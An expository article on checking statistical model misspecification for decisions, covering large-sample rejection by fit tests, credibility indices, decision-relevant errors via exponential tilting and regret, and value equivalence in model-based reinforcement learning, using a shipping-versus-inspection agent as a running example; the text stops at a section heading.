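# Choosing model misspecification checks that matter for the decision

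## Why enough data rejects every approximate model

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions used to describe how data arise. Hospitals use models to predict deaths in intensive care, and manufacturers use them to predict how many parts will be faulty. A model is misspecified when its family does not include the distribution that produced the data. For example, a model that allows only for a fair coin is misspecified for a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time, though few people betting on the coin would need to account for the difference.

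Some misspecification matters, especially when someone acts on the model's predictions. An automated agent with a badly wrong model may take harmful actions with full confidence. It would do better to defer, which means handing the decision to a mentor (a human or another trusted decision-maker). To know when to defer, the agent needs some check on its model, and statistics offers many ready-made tests. But the usual tests check whether a model is exactly right, and nearly all working models are approximations, so the tests will reject them given enough data. An agent that acts on its model until it fails such a test will therefore eventually defer with almost any model.

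### Fit tests and their power

A fit test tests the hypothesis that the model is exactly right. The analyst computes a number that measures how far the data lie from the model's predictions, and works out how that number would vary from sample to sample if the model were true. The p-value is the share of such samples in which the number would be at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value falls below a chosen significance level, by convention 5%, the test rejects the model.

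Such a test can reject a true model, which at the 5% level happens in one sample out of twenty, or pass a false one. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a hypothesis that is false. Power depends on the kind of error in the model as well as its size. A test that compares averages has little power against a model that gets the average right but the spread wrong. An omnibus test is a fit test that responds to every kind of departure from the model, so it appeals to analysts who do not know in advance where the model fails.

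### Two fault rates, both slightly wrong

Suppose an agent must either ship or inspect each unit from two groups, A and B. Shipping a faulty unit costs 100, while inspection costs 2 per unit and catches every fault. The agent's model estimates fault rates of 0.005 in A and 0.018 in B, which imply average shipping costs of 0.50 and 1.80 per unit. Both are below 2, so the agent ships everything. The true rates are 0.008 and 0.023. The model is wrong about both groups, but only the error in B changes what the agent should do, because shipping there costs 2.30 per unit on average.

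Suppose the agent has records of *n* units from one group. Write p₀ for the model's fault rate, p₁ for the true rate and p̂ for the share of faults in the records. If the model were right, p̂ would scatter around p₀ with a standard error of s₀/√n, where s₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) is the standard deviation for a single unit. The z-score expresses the gap between data and model in units of that standard error:

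z = (p̂ − p₀) / (s₀/√n) = √n · (p̂ − p₀) / s₀

The gap p̂ − p₀ is the sum of two parts, the distance from the observed rate to the true one and the distance from the true rate to the model's:

z = √n · (p̂ − p₁) / s₀ + √n · (p₁ − p₀) / s₀

The first term is sampling noise. The typical gap between the observed rate and the true rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the factor √n cancels this, so the term has the same spread at every sample size (1.26 in group A, 1.13 in group B). The second term contains the model's error, p₁ − p₀, which doesn't shrink with more data, so the factor √n makes this term grow without limit. A two-sided 5% test rejects when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. These thresholds are fixed, so the probability of rejection approaches 1 as n grows.

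If each group has 100,000 recorded units and the observed rates equal the true ones, the z-score is 0.003 / √(0.005 × 0.995 / 100,000) = 13.45 for group A and 0.005 / √(0.018 × 0.982 / 100,000) = 11.89 for group B. A correct model would practically never produce scores this large. The table gives the expected scores for shorter and longer records.

| Recorded units per group | Expected z, group A | Expected z, group B |
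|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 4.25 | 3.76 |
| 100,000 | 13.45 | 11.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 42.53 | 37.61 |

The test has a power of about 0.5 when the expected score equals the threshold, which happens at n = (1.96 · s₀ / (p₁ − p₀))². This is roughly 2,100 units for group A and 2,700 for group B. At 10,000 units, the power exceeds 0.9 in both groups. By the same formula, an error one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many observations to detect. For the coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time, a test of fairness reaches a power of 0.5 after about 960,000 tosses.

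Fault rates are only the simplest case. Pearson's chi-squared test adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, give the general rule that when a model is close to the truth, its error raises the expected value of the statistic by *n* times the squared distance between model and truth. With only two outcomes, faulty and sound, the chi-squared statistic is z², so it grows linearly with *n* because z grows with the square root of *n*. A test avoids this growth only if the model's error leaves the tested quantity unchanged, which makes the distance zero. An omnibus test is sensitive to every kind of error, so it will reach 50% power against any false model at some finite sample size.

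With a stricter significance level, the test needs more data to reject the model. At 0.1%, the threshold for z rises to 3.29, and the test reaches 50% power at about 6,000 units for group A and 7,700 for group B, both far below 100,000.

### Berkson's paradox and the credibility index

Joseph Berkson described the problem in 1938, having noticed in long practice with the chi-squared test that p-values tend to be small whenever the counts are large. He argued that a normal curve fitted to any real measurements of physical quantities will give a p-value below every usual limit of significance once there are something like 200,000 observations. In a passage that Lindsay and Liu quote at length, he concluded that testing a large sample is "no test at all" if the analyst knows beforehand that it will reject. Testing a smaller sample seemed useless to him too, since statisticians agree that a large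 sample is better than a small one.

Berkson's premise is empirical: no real quantity follows the normal curve exactly. Estima's *Diagnostics in Large Samples*, a page in the manual of the econometrics program RATS, points out that actual data usually have bounds and the normal curve has none. It illustrates the effect with the Jarque-Bera test, which checks for normality by looking at the asymmetry of the data and the weight of the tails. The data come from a *t* distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which for practical purposes is barely distinguishable from a normal one. The p-value is 0.80 at 100 observations, 0.27 at 1,000 and 0.014 at 5,000, and at 100,000 it is zero to six decimal places. (Each figure comes from a single sample, so the fall is uneven.)

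Estima also tries a threshold that rises with the logarithm of the sample size, as in the Bayesian information criterion, which is commonly used to choose between models. This threshold delays rejection but doesn't prevent it. At 10,000 observations the statistic is 16.9, still below the threshold of 18.4, but at 100,000 the statistic is 96.5 and the threshold is only 23.0. A quantity that grows in proportion to *n* eventually exceeds one that grows with log *n*.

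The same manual page gives a time-series example with less data. Analysts often test whether a model's errors are correlated over time by adding up the squared correlations at many lags and multiplying by the number of observations. With 2,500 observations and 25 lags, correlations of only 0.03 give a p-value of 0.0003, and Estima doubts that any change to the model could remove them. Estima does not advise ignoring such tests, since large correlations at the first or second lag suggest that the model can be improved. Analysts can also split the sample in two to see whether a suspicious pattern appears in both halves.

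Lindsay and Liu use the dependence on sample size that troubled Berkson. If every false model fails at some sample size, that sample size is some indication of how good the model is. They define the model credibility index, N*, as the number of observations at which a 5% fit test rejects the model half the time. N* is infinite for a model that is exactly right. In the inspection example, it is about 2,100 for the model's rate in group A and about 2,700 for its rate in group B. These values don't depend on how many units the agent has recorded.

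Their main illustration uses the blood pressures of 1,239 women from New Zealand. Plotted against a normal distribution, the values follow a straight line except at the tails, and Lindsay and Liu think many statisticians would be happy with a normal model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the model, rejects normality with p = 0.0016. To find N*, they drew repeated samples of various sizes from the 1,239 values and ran the test on each. It rejected normality 13% of the time with 100 observations, half the time with 315 and about 90% of the time with 695, so N* is 315 by this test. It is 220 by the Shapiro-Wilk test and 240 by the chi-squared test.

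The figure of 315 applies when these 1,239 women are treated as the whole population. It would be an unreliable estimate for women in general, because the data set is only about four times the size of the samples drawn from it, and Lindsay and Liu warn of considerable uncertainty when that ratio is below about ten. Their simulations also show that this way of resampling tends to underestimate N*.

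Two of their other data sets show how badly a test statistic can rank models. One is a table of 592 people by hair colour and eye colour, and the other is a table of 25,263 cases by income and number of children. The model for each table is that the two characteristics are independent. The chi-squared statistic is 138 for the first table and 569 for the second, and the test rejects independence in both with tiny p-values. Yet N* is 32 for hair and eyes and 425 for income and children. Dividing each statistic by its sample size gives the same ranking as N*, with 0.23 for the first table and 0.02 for the second. The second table is much closer to independence and has the larger statistic only because it has about forty times as many cases.

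A test can reject a model because of errors unrelated to what the model describes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject normality (p above 0.10) for the heights of 2,603 women in a survey, given in centimetres to one decimal place. When Lindsay and Liu rounded the same heights to whole centimetres, the p-value dropped to 0.000.

### A calibration test in large patient samples

Medicine provides the best-documented case because hospital databases grew quickly while researchers kept using the same test. Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome such as death in hospital. Researchers commonly use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test to check its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into ten equal groups, compare expected and observed deaths in each group, and combine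 the differences into a chi-squared statistic.

A simulation study, *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (2007), measured how this test responds to a small error of known size. It simulated intensive-care patients whose risk of death depended on 23 variables, in data sets of 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 patients, with 1,000 data sets of each size. When the predictions were exactly right, the number of patients did not affect how often the test rejected the model. When observed mortality differed from predicted mortality by 0.4%, the test rejected the model in 10% of the data sets with 5,000 patients, in 34% of those with 10,000 and in all of those with 50,000. The results for exact predictions rule out a defect that would make the test unreliable in any large sample, so the test was detecting a real error, though one that would hardly concern a hospital.

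Liu and Fernández (2020), in *Discussion on "Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models"*, tested larger samples, using a version of the test for outcomes with three to five ordered categories. They left a small term out of the fitted model and counted rejections at the 5% level. The rejection rate rose from about 3 or 4% at 25,000 observations to between 52% and 72% at one million. Some of this rise may be due to the size of the omitted term, which they also varied and which grew between 25,000 and 100,000 observations. From 100,000 to one million observations, the term shrank by a fifth and the rejection rate still rose from 10% or less to more than 50%, so the extra data alone can explain that part of the rise.

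A large sample does not guarantee rejection. Lemeshow's lecture *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models* (2018) reports Hosmer-Lemeshow tests of an intensive-care model on the 37,913 patients used to develop it. The p-value was 0.66 with ten groups, and it never fell below 0.05 across 28 groupings of between 10 and 1,000 groups. Models usually fit best on the data used to develop them, which helps to explain the result. The result would also be expected if the model's credibility index were above 37,913. The argument implies that every false model has a finite limit, but not where that limit is.

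Statisticians have tried to make the test less sensitive in large samples. One proposal, which Lemeshow describes, is to lower the test's power by using more groups as the sample grows, such as 34 groups for 2,000 patients and 130 for 4,000. The formula for the number of groups fails above 25,000 patients, and Yu, Xu and Zhu (2017), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets*, report that the method also performs poorly for some models below that limit. Another proposal is to draw 100 subsets of 5,000 patients from a very large data set and conclude that the model fits badly only if the test rejects it in more than ten of them. Neither adjustment depends on how much a given error would matter. Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, instead propose a measure of misfit that does not depend on the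 sample size, and a test that allows a margin of error.

In small samples, by contrast, a model can pass a test despite important errors. *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, a systematic review of 26 surgical risk models, found that only about ten reported any check of calibration, most often the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, and many of those passed. The reviewers caution that the test has little power in small samples and may miss errors that matter to patients.

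Researchers can also misapply the large-sample argument to small samples. In *A parsimonious nomogram for individualized prediction of 1-year functional outcome after STN-DBS*, a study of brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, the test rejected the model with p = 0.031. The researchers gave the result little weight, partly because the test is sensitive to sample size. But they had only 184 patients, too few for sample size to explain the rejection, so it points to a sizeable error or to chance.

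### Deferring after every rejection

Suppose the inspection agent defers whenever a 5% fit test rejects its model. With 100 units on record per group, the test rejects the model's rate about 19% of the time in group A, where two faults are enough to push z past 1.96, and about 8% of the time in group B, so the agent usually acts on its model. Somewhere between 2,000 and 3,000 units per group, the agent becomes as likely to defer as not, and past 10,000 it is almost certain to defer. The agent therefore relies on its model when it has little evidence about it and gives it up once it has plenty, even though only the length of the record has changed, not the model's error or the costs of shipping and inspecting.

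The mentor gains little from this, because a rejection that was certain in advance carries almost no information, for the reason Berkson gave. The mentor must now decide about units in both groups without knowing which error deserves attention, and an agent that always defers saves nobody any work.

Correcting the model after a rejection is better than deferring for good, and it works for a time. With 100,000 records per group, the agent can replace its two rates with 0.008 and 0.023, which brings both z-scores to zero. But the new model still assumes, for example, that faults occur independently and that the rates stay constant from month to month, and neither assumption would hold exactly in a real factory. Each assumption has its own credibility index, and once the record grows past that index, a test is likely to reject the assumption. The heights of the 2,603 women suggest that rounding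 in the data will eventually cause a rejection too.

Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems face a similar choice. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) deals with models that companies retrain regularly on the latest batch of data. Because of software bugs, nearly every batch has some corrupted features (input variables), so a system that blocks retraining at every sign of corruption does so far too often and leaves the company running out-of-date models. According to the paper, the hard part is telling when a batch is corrupted enough to justify blocking. Like deference, blocking is safe but has a drawback, and doing it at every detectable flaw defeats the purpose of having the system.

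An agent that runs many tests tends to reject its model sooner. Even if the model were exactly right, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one rejection 64% of the time, and 100 tests would do so 99% of the time. Some monitoring systems run tests on this scale, comparing the current and past distributions of every feature with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that comparing each new batch with a running sample of past data leads to too many false alerts.

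When the model is wrong in several places, the test with the smallest credibility index largely determines how much data it takes to reject the model. At 2,100 units per group, the inspection agent's test has about 50% power for group A and somewhat less for group B, but the chance that at least one test rejects is already about 70%.

The standard remedy for running many tests is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false rejection under a correct model at or below 5%, instead of 64% or 99%. It helps much less when the model is slightly wrong. With 100 tests, the sample size needed for 50% power rises from 2,100 to about 6,700 units for group A and from 2,700 to about 8,600 for group B. At 100,000 units, the scores of 13.45 and 11.89 would exceed even the threshold for a million tests, about 5.45.

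## Finding the model errors that would change the decision

Whether an error in a model does harm depends on what someone uses the model for. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) gives a simple example in which a statistician fits a normal curve to measurements that follow an exponential distribution, which is strongly lopsided. With a large sample, the fitted curve will still give a good estimate of the average, so a decision that depends only on the average can tolerate the error. But the estimate of how often measurements fall within a certain interval may be far off, which could mislead a decision that depends on it.

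An agent can therefore start from the decision and work back to the model errors that would change it. It lists its possible actions and the loss from each one under each outcome, then uses the model to find the action with the lowest expected loss. Finally, it works out how wrong the model would have to be for another action to do better.

### From losses to a break-even rate

In the inspection example, shipping a unit costs 100*p* on average at a fault rate of *p*, and inspecting it costs 2. The two actions cost the same at the break-even rate of *p* = 2/100 = 0.02. The model's rates of 0.005 for group A and 0.018 for group B are both below this.

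In A, the true rate would have to exceed the model's by 0.015 for inspection to become the better choice. The actual difference is 0.003, so the error doesn't affect the choice. In B, a difference of 0.002 is enough, and the actual difference is 0.005. The error in B is therefore decision-relevant, meaning that it makes the model's preferred action worse than another available action.

Regret is the expected loss of the action taken minus that of the best available action, both computed from the true probabilities. Shipping a unit from B costs 2.30 on average and inspecting it costs 2, so shipping has a regret of 0.30 per unit, or 3,000 for every 10,000 units. Shipping a unit from A costs 0.80 on average instead of the predicted 0.50. That error would upset a budget, but inspecting would cost more than shipping, so the regret is zero.

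The direction of an error matters as well as its size. If the true rate in B were 0.010, the model's error would be larger than it is now, but shipping would still be the right decision.

Whether an error changes the decision also depends on the available actions. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the agent must treat all units alike. The average fault rate is 0.0115 according to the model and 0.0155 in reality. Both are below 0.02, so shipping everything is the better of the two options despite the error in B. That error would matter only if the agent could treat B separately.

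The losses may also be wrong. If a shipped fault cost more than about 111 instead of 100, inspecting B would be the better choice at the model's own rate. For A, the cost would have to exceed 400. Watson and Holmes treat the losses as known and acknowledge that a full analysis would also have to question them.

### The worst distribution near the model

With a single fault rate, the agent can find the break-even point by division. But most models have many uncertain quantities, and several can be wrong at once. Watson and Holmes deal with this by finding the distribution with the highest expected loss among all those within a certain distance of the model.

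They measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let *p*(x) be the probability that the model gives to outcome x, and *q*(x) the probability under some alternative. The distance from the model to the alternative is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x) / p(x))

where the sum runs over all outcomes and the logarithm is natural. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so the order matters. Watson and Holmes put the alternative first because D(q‖p) then measures how much predictive accuracy someone loses, on a logarithmic scale, by using the model when outcomes really follow *q*. They apply it only to the quantities that enter the loss, which spares them from describing every possible error in a large model.

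Take all distributions with D(q‖p) ≤ C, for some radius C, and let L(x) be the loss from a given action. To find the distribution with the highest expected loss, replace the limit on distance with a penalty and maximise

E_q[L] − D(q‖p) / λ

where E_q[L] is the expected loss under *q* and λ is a positive number. A larger λ makes the penalty lighter and lets *q* move further from the model. Now define a new distribution

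q_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λL(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives λL(x) = log(q_λ(x) / p(x)) + log Z. Substituting this for the loss turns the quantity to be maximised into

(log Z − D(q‖q_λ)) / λ

Z does not depend on *q*, and D(q‖q_λ) is zero when *q* is q_λ and positive otherwise, so q_λ maximises the penalised quantity. If λ is chosen so that q_λ is at distance C from the model, no other distribution within that distance can have a higher expected loss, because its penalised quantity would then be higher too.

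This operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales. At λ = 0 the result is the model itself. As λ grows, the probability moves towards the worst outcome the model allows. In the limit the agent follows the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, which guards against the worst outcome however unlikely it is. Watson and Holmes consider that rule too pessimistic for practical use because it ignores the evidence about which outcomes are plausible.

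To find the radius C at which its choice would change, the agent applies the tilt to the preferred action's loss minus an alternative's loss. Under the model, the expected difference is negative because the preferred action has the lower expected loss. The worst-case expected difference rises as C grows, and when it reaches zero, the alternative is as good as the preferred action under at least one distribution within the radius. With several alternatives, the agent repeats the calculation for each and keeps the smallest C.

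Computing the worst-case loss of each action separately, though simpler, would compare the two actions under different distributions, which can't both be true.

### The critical distances for A and B

In the inspection example, shipping costs 98 more than inspection if the unit is faulty and 2 less if it is sound. Tilting by λ multiplies the odds of a fault by exp(100λ). Raising the fault rate to 0.02 requires multiplying the model's odds by 4.06 in group A (λ = 0.0140) and by 1.11 in group B (λ = 0.0011).

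With only two outcomes, the distance from a model rate *p* to another rate *q* is

D = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For group A, the distance from the model to the break-even rate is 0.02 · log(0.02/0.005) + 0.98 · log(0.98/0.995) = 0.0277 − 0.0149 = 0.0128. The same calculation for group B gives 0.00011. Replacing 0.02 with each group's true rate gives the distance from the model to the truth.

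| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's fault rate | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| True fault rate | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Distance from model to break-even rate | 0.0128 | 0.00011 |
| Distance from model to truth | 0.00076 | 0.00065 |
| Regret of shipping, per unit | 0 | 0.30 |

The model's error about A is larger than its error about B. But the error about A is only 6% of the size needed to change the choice, while the error about B is six times the size needed.

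This also explains why the fit test gave A the higher score. The test measures how far the model is from the truth and does not account for the costs of shipping and inspecting.

The model's choice is fragile when the preferred action's advantage is small compared with the spread of possible losses. Watson and Holmes prove that, for small λ, the worst-case expected loss rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. The distance from the model grows as λ² times half that variance. The critical distance is therefore approximately the square of the advantage divided by twice the variance. In B, shipping has an expected advantage of 0.20 per unit and its loss has a variance of about 177, which gives 0.00011, as before. In A, the advantage is 1.50 and the variance about 50, which gives 0.023. This is well above the exact 0.0128 because the formula is accurate only for small λ.

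An error smaller than the critical distance cannot change the choice, whatever form it takes, but a larger error may be harmless. If the true rate in B were 0.010, its distance from the model would be about twenty times the critical distance, and the agent would still be right to ship. An agent that checked only the distance would therefore raise concerns about a model that was too cautious.

### Applying the method to larger models

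Analysts often represent a complicated model by a large set of simulated outcomes. They can tilt such a model without refitting it by giving each outcome a weight of exp(λL), where L is the outcome's loss. The approximation gets worse as λ grows, because a few high-loss outcomes take most of the weight. Watson and Holmes suggest increasing λ no further than the point where 1% of the outcomes carry 99% of the weight.

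Watson and Holmes try this on a fictitious public-health decision from earlier research, the choice between funding a new vaccine and continuing to treat patients as they fall ill. The model has 28 parameters. Continuing to treat patients has a slightly lower expected loss, but its loss varies much more. When they compare each option under its own worst case, the vaccine becomes preferable at a very small distance from the model.

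Watson and Holmes also use a check that gives the simulated outcomes random weights instead of looking for the worst distribution. They repeat this many times and count how often each option has the lower expected loss. The vaccine never has the lower expected loss in most repetitions, even when the weights vary widely. This result is more reassuring because random weights are as likely to favour low losses as high ones, whereas tilting puts extra weight on high losses. Which result should count depends on how much the decision maker wants to guard against errors in the harmful direction.

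Their other application is breast cancer screening, where the choice is the age at the first scan and the interval between scans. Of the six best schedules under the model, the top one starts at 59 and screens every 15 months. A small tilt is enough to make starting at 55 better, because about a tenth of the simulated outcomes account for most of the expected loss. The ranking is also unstable under random weights. When the weights vary widely, the schedule that ranked last of the six under the model comes out best more often than any other.

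However, the six schedules have nearly the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one would add little to it. Watson and Holmes describe the expected loss here as robust and the decision as not robust. An agent that looked only for changes in the preferred action would find this model alarming unless it also computed the regret. Any tolerance for model error therefore has to account for the size of the regret.

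Once a decision turns out to be sensitive, the analyst can also use the simulated values to find which part of the model is responsible. In a model that combines a prior distribution with data, Watson and Holmes remove the influence of a single observation by dividing each value's weight by the probability it gives to that observation, and they remove the influence of the prior in the same way. If removing one observation changes the preferred action, that observation is worth checking before anyone acts on the model.

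In the formula for q_λ, tilting multiplies the model's probabilities, so an outcome with probability zero keeps probability zero at every λ. Any distribution that allows such an outcome is infinitely far from the model and therefore outside every radius. If the inspection agent's model has no category for units that catch fire, tilting will not add one. Simulated outcomes restrict the method further, because tilting can only reweight those that the simulation happened to produce. An agent needs other ways to guard against errors outside the range of outcomes its model allows.

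### Regret over states outside the model

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, starts with everything the decision maker believes could be true, which he calls the state space. A model replaces it with a simpler set of possibilities, the model space, which may leave out some feasible states or contain only idealised ones. In practice, people often fit a model and then act as if its estimates were exact. Manski advises judging any such decision rule by how well it performs across the state space, including the states that the model excludes.

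He measures performance by regret. In a choice between two actions, a rule's expected regret in a given state is the probability that the data will lead to the worse action, multiplied by the difference in loss between the two. Suppose the inspection agent ships group B whenever fewer than 20 of 1,000 recorded units were faulty. If the true rate is 0.023, the agent wrongly ships the group about a quarter of the time, and the expected regret is about 0.07 per unit. Closer to the break-even rate, mistakes are more likely, but each one adds less to the loss. If the true rate is 0.0201, the agent ships almost half the time, but each mistake adds only 0.01 per unit, so the expected regret falls to about 0.005.

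A conventional significance test limits the probability of error regardless of how serious the error would be. Manski objects that a given probability of error should be less acceptable when more is at stake. He and Tetenov compared two rules for choosing a medical treatment after a trial. The first is to adopt a new treatment only if a test rejects the hypothesis that it is no better, and the second is to choose whichever treatment did better on average. Over a wide range of sample sizes and trial designs, the second rule always had a much lower maximum regret.

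Manski's analysis of young offenders in Utah shows that a model can fit the data perfectly without settling which decision is best. Judges had sentenced 11% of the offenders to confinement. Of those confined, 23% committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41% of those not confined. If the state now had to choose one policy for everyone, these figures would favour releasing all offenders, by 0.41 to 0.23, provided judges had in effect chosen sentences at random.

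No fit test on these records could reject the assumption of random sentencing, however many cases they covered, because the records don't show what would have happened to each offender under the other sentence. Without the assumption, the data give only bounds. If the state confined everyone, the share with no new offence could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.915, because nothing is known about how the 89% who were not confined would have responded. If it confined nobody, the share would be between 0.365 and 0.475. The maximum regret is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.915 − 0.365 = 0.55 for confining nobody. Minimising the maximum regret therefore means confining everyone, the opposite of what the model recommends.

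This is weak support for confinement. The regret of 0.55 arises only if every offender the judges released would have stayed out of trouble after confinement, and every offender they confined would have offended again after release. Few people would consider that feasible, and ruling it out could reverse the ranking. Still, the case for release in this example depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data.

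Another of Manski's problems, predicting an average when some values are missing, shows more clearly how much the choice of states matters. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1 and a fifth of them are missing. Analysts often use the average of the observed values, which is reasonable if values are missing at random. In the worst case, where all observed values are 1 and all missing ones are 0, this average is off by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. Replacing every missing value with 0.5 limits the error to 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. But if the analyst can rule out a difference of more than 0.5 between the averages of the observed and the missing values, the worst error of the simple average also falls to 0.1, and in large samples the two methods have the same maximum regret.

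The inspection agent could apply Manski's approach by listing the fault rates it can't rule out. If the range for A is 0.003 to 0.010, shipping is the best action throughout. If the range for B is 0.016 to 0.026, the maximum regret is 0.60 per unit for shipping and 0.40 for inspection. An agent that minimises its maximum regret would inspect B, even though the model's estimate of 0.018 favours shipping.

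Manski compares his approach with that of Watson and Holmes. Research on robust decisions starts with a model and enlarges it a little in every direction. He accepts this as a special case of his own approach if the enlarged model covers everything the researcher considers feasible. But published work often doesn't say whether the enlarged model meets this condition, and the enlargement often relaxes strong assumptions only modestly.

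Evaluating regret over a state space avoids that restriction, because the list of states can include ones that have zero probability under the model. But someone has to write the list, and any outcome nobody thought of will be missing from it, as it was from the model. The analyst also has to calculate the regret for every state or for a fine grid of them, which can take a lot of computation. Watson and Holmes's method needs only the model and the losses, so it is easier to run as a first check.

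### Sequential decisions and value equivalence

Many agents make a series of decisions in which each action affects the situations they face later. The model must then predict what follows each action, so it can be wrong in far more ways. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have asked which of these errors would lead to worse plans.

A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state. The value of a policy in a state, written v_π(s), is the total reward that the agent can expect by following the policy π from there, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1. To calculate it, the agent starts with any guess *v* about the values of states and repeatedly applies the Bellman update

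T_π v(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)]

where *r* is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the expectation is over the actions of the policy and the transitions that follow. With repetition the result converges to v_π. The model enters this calculation only through the expectation.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when two models are interchangeable. Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states, two models are value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy and every function.

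For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth 8. A model that predicts it always leads to a third state, worth 6, is wrong about every transition, and a fit test would reject it after a single observation. But the expected value is 6 in both cases, so a planner that uses these values loses nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this way of learning models a "task-relevant misspecification".

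As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models satisfy the definition. If they include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model does. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes the looser requirement that the model give the correct value v_π for every policy in the set. Many imperfect models can meet it even when the set contains all policies, because a model can predict anything about a feature that has no effect on value, such as the background of an image.

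If a model gives correct values for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, then any policy that is optimal in the model is provably optimal in the real environment too. The guarantee fails if even one of these policies is left out, because it might be the only optimal one, and the planner will choose another if the model undervalues it. So the model must be right about better policies that the agent might overlook, as well as those it already follows.

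Value equivalence is sufficient for a good decision but not necessary. In the inspection example, each action corresponds to a one-step policy. The model gives the correct cost of inspection but underestimates the cost of shipping by 0.30 in A and 0.50 in B. It therefore isn't value equivalent in either group, but it still leads to the right action in A.

A planner can also tolerate small errors in value. Suppose the model's value for every relevant policy is within ε of the true one. The model can then overestimate the value of the policy it ranks highest by at most ε and underestimate the value of the best policy by at most ε, so the regret is at most 2ε. More precisely, the regret is at most the sum of the errors for those two policies. In group B, these errors are 0.50 for shipping and zero for inspection, so the regret can't exceed 0.50, and the actual regret is 0.30.

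Models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues (2020) show that this can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because fitting a model of limited capacity means trading accuracy on predictions that matter for planning against accuracy on those that don't. They fitted models by both methods to data from a random policy, then tested the resulting plans in simple environments. In the tasks of navigating four rooms and catching a falling object, value-equivalent models led to better plans at every model size, and the advantage was largest for the most restricted models.

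MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, is the best-known application of the idea. It learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but its model doesn't have to reproduce the next position. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in this kind of training when the model draws the next state from a distribution. The training loss compares the value of one state drawn from the model with the value of one observed state, so it penalises the model for any variation in its predictions.

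In the example with states worth 4 and 8, a perfectly correct model draws each state half the time, and its average squared error against the observed values is 8. A model that always predicts 7 has an average squared error of only 5, although the correct expected value is 6. Minimizing this error would therefore select the wrong model. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two states from the model, estimating the variance of its predictions and subtracting it. This reduces the correct model's loss from 8 to 4 and leaves the other model's at 5. The correction fixes how the model is learned, but it does not ensure that training with MuZero's loss produces the right value for each separate state, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning those values with a standard method.

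Even without randomness, a learned model may give correct values for too few policies. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents in three deterministic environments, two control tasks and an Atari game. They used each agent's model to predict the rewards from various policies and compared the predictions with the real results. The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and the errors grew as the policies differed more from the one that had collected the training data. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because improving requires changing the policy. MuZero's search reduces the problem by favouring actions that its learned policy already rates highly, where the model is more accurate.

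## Choosing a test quantity that responds to those errors

Once the agent knows which errors would change its decision, it has to look for them in past data using a test quantity. This is a number, computed from the data and sometimes also from the model's parameters, that the agent uses to compare the model with reality. The choice of quantity determines which errors the check can find.

### Posterior predictive checks

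A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution over its parameters and combines it with data. The result is a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each parameter value is in light of the data. A posterior predictive check then takes four steps:

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Use them to simulate a replicated data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute the test quantity on the replicated data and on the real data.
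4. Repeat many times and find the share of repetitions in which the replicated value is at least as large as the real one.

This share is an estimate of the tail probability

p = P(T(y_rep, θ) ≥ T(y, θ) | y)

where T is the test quantity, y the real data, y_rep the replicated data and θ the parameters. A value close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely generates data that resemble the real data in this respect.

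Guttman proposed the method in 1967 and Rubin in 1984, both using quantities that depend only on the data. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended it to quantities that also depend on the parameters, which they call discrepancies. The analyst can choose a discrepancy that tests a single assumption. *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a normal model with unknown mean μ and data that the analyst suspects are skewed. The discrepancy is the absolute value of the average of (z − μ)³ over the observations z. In symmetric data the positive and negative cubes roughly cancel, so a large value suggests skew. The analyst doesn't need to know μ, because each draw from the posterior supplies a value.

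### Passing on the average and failing on the tail

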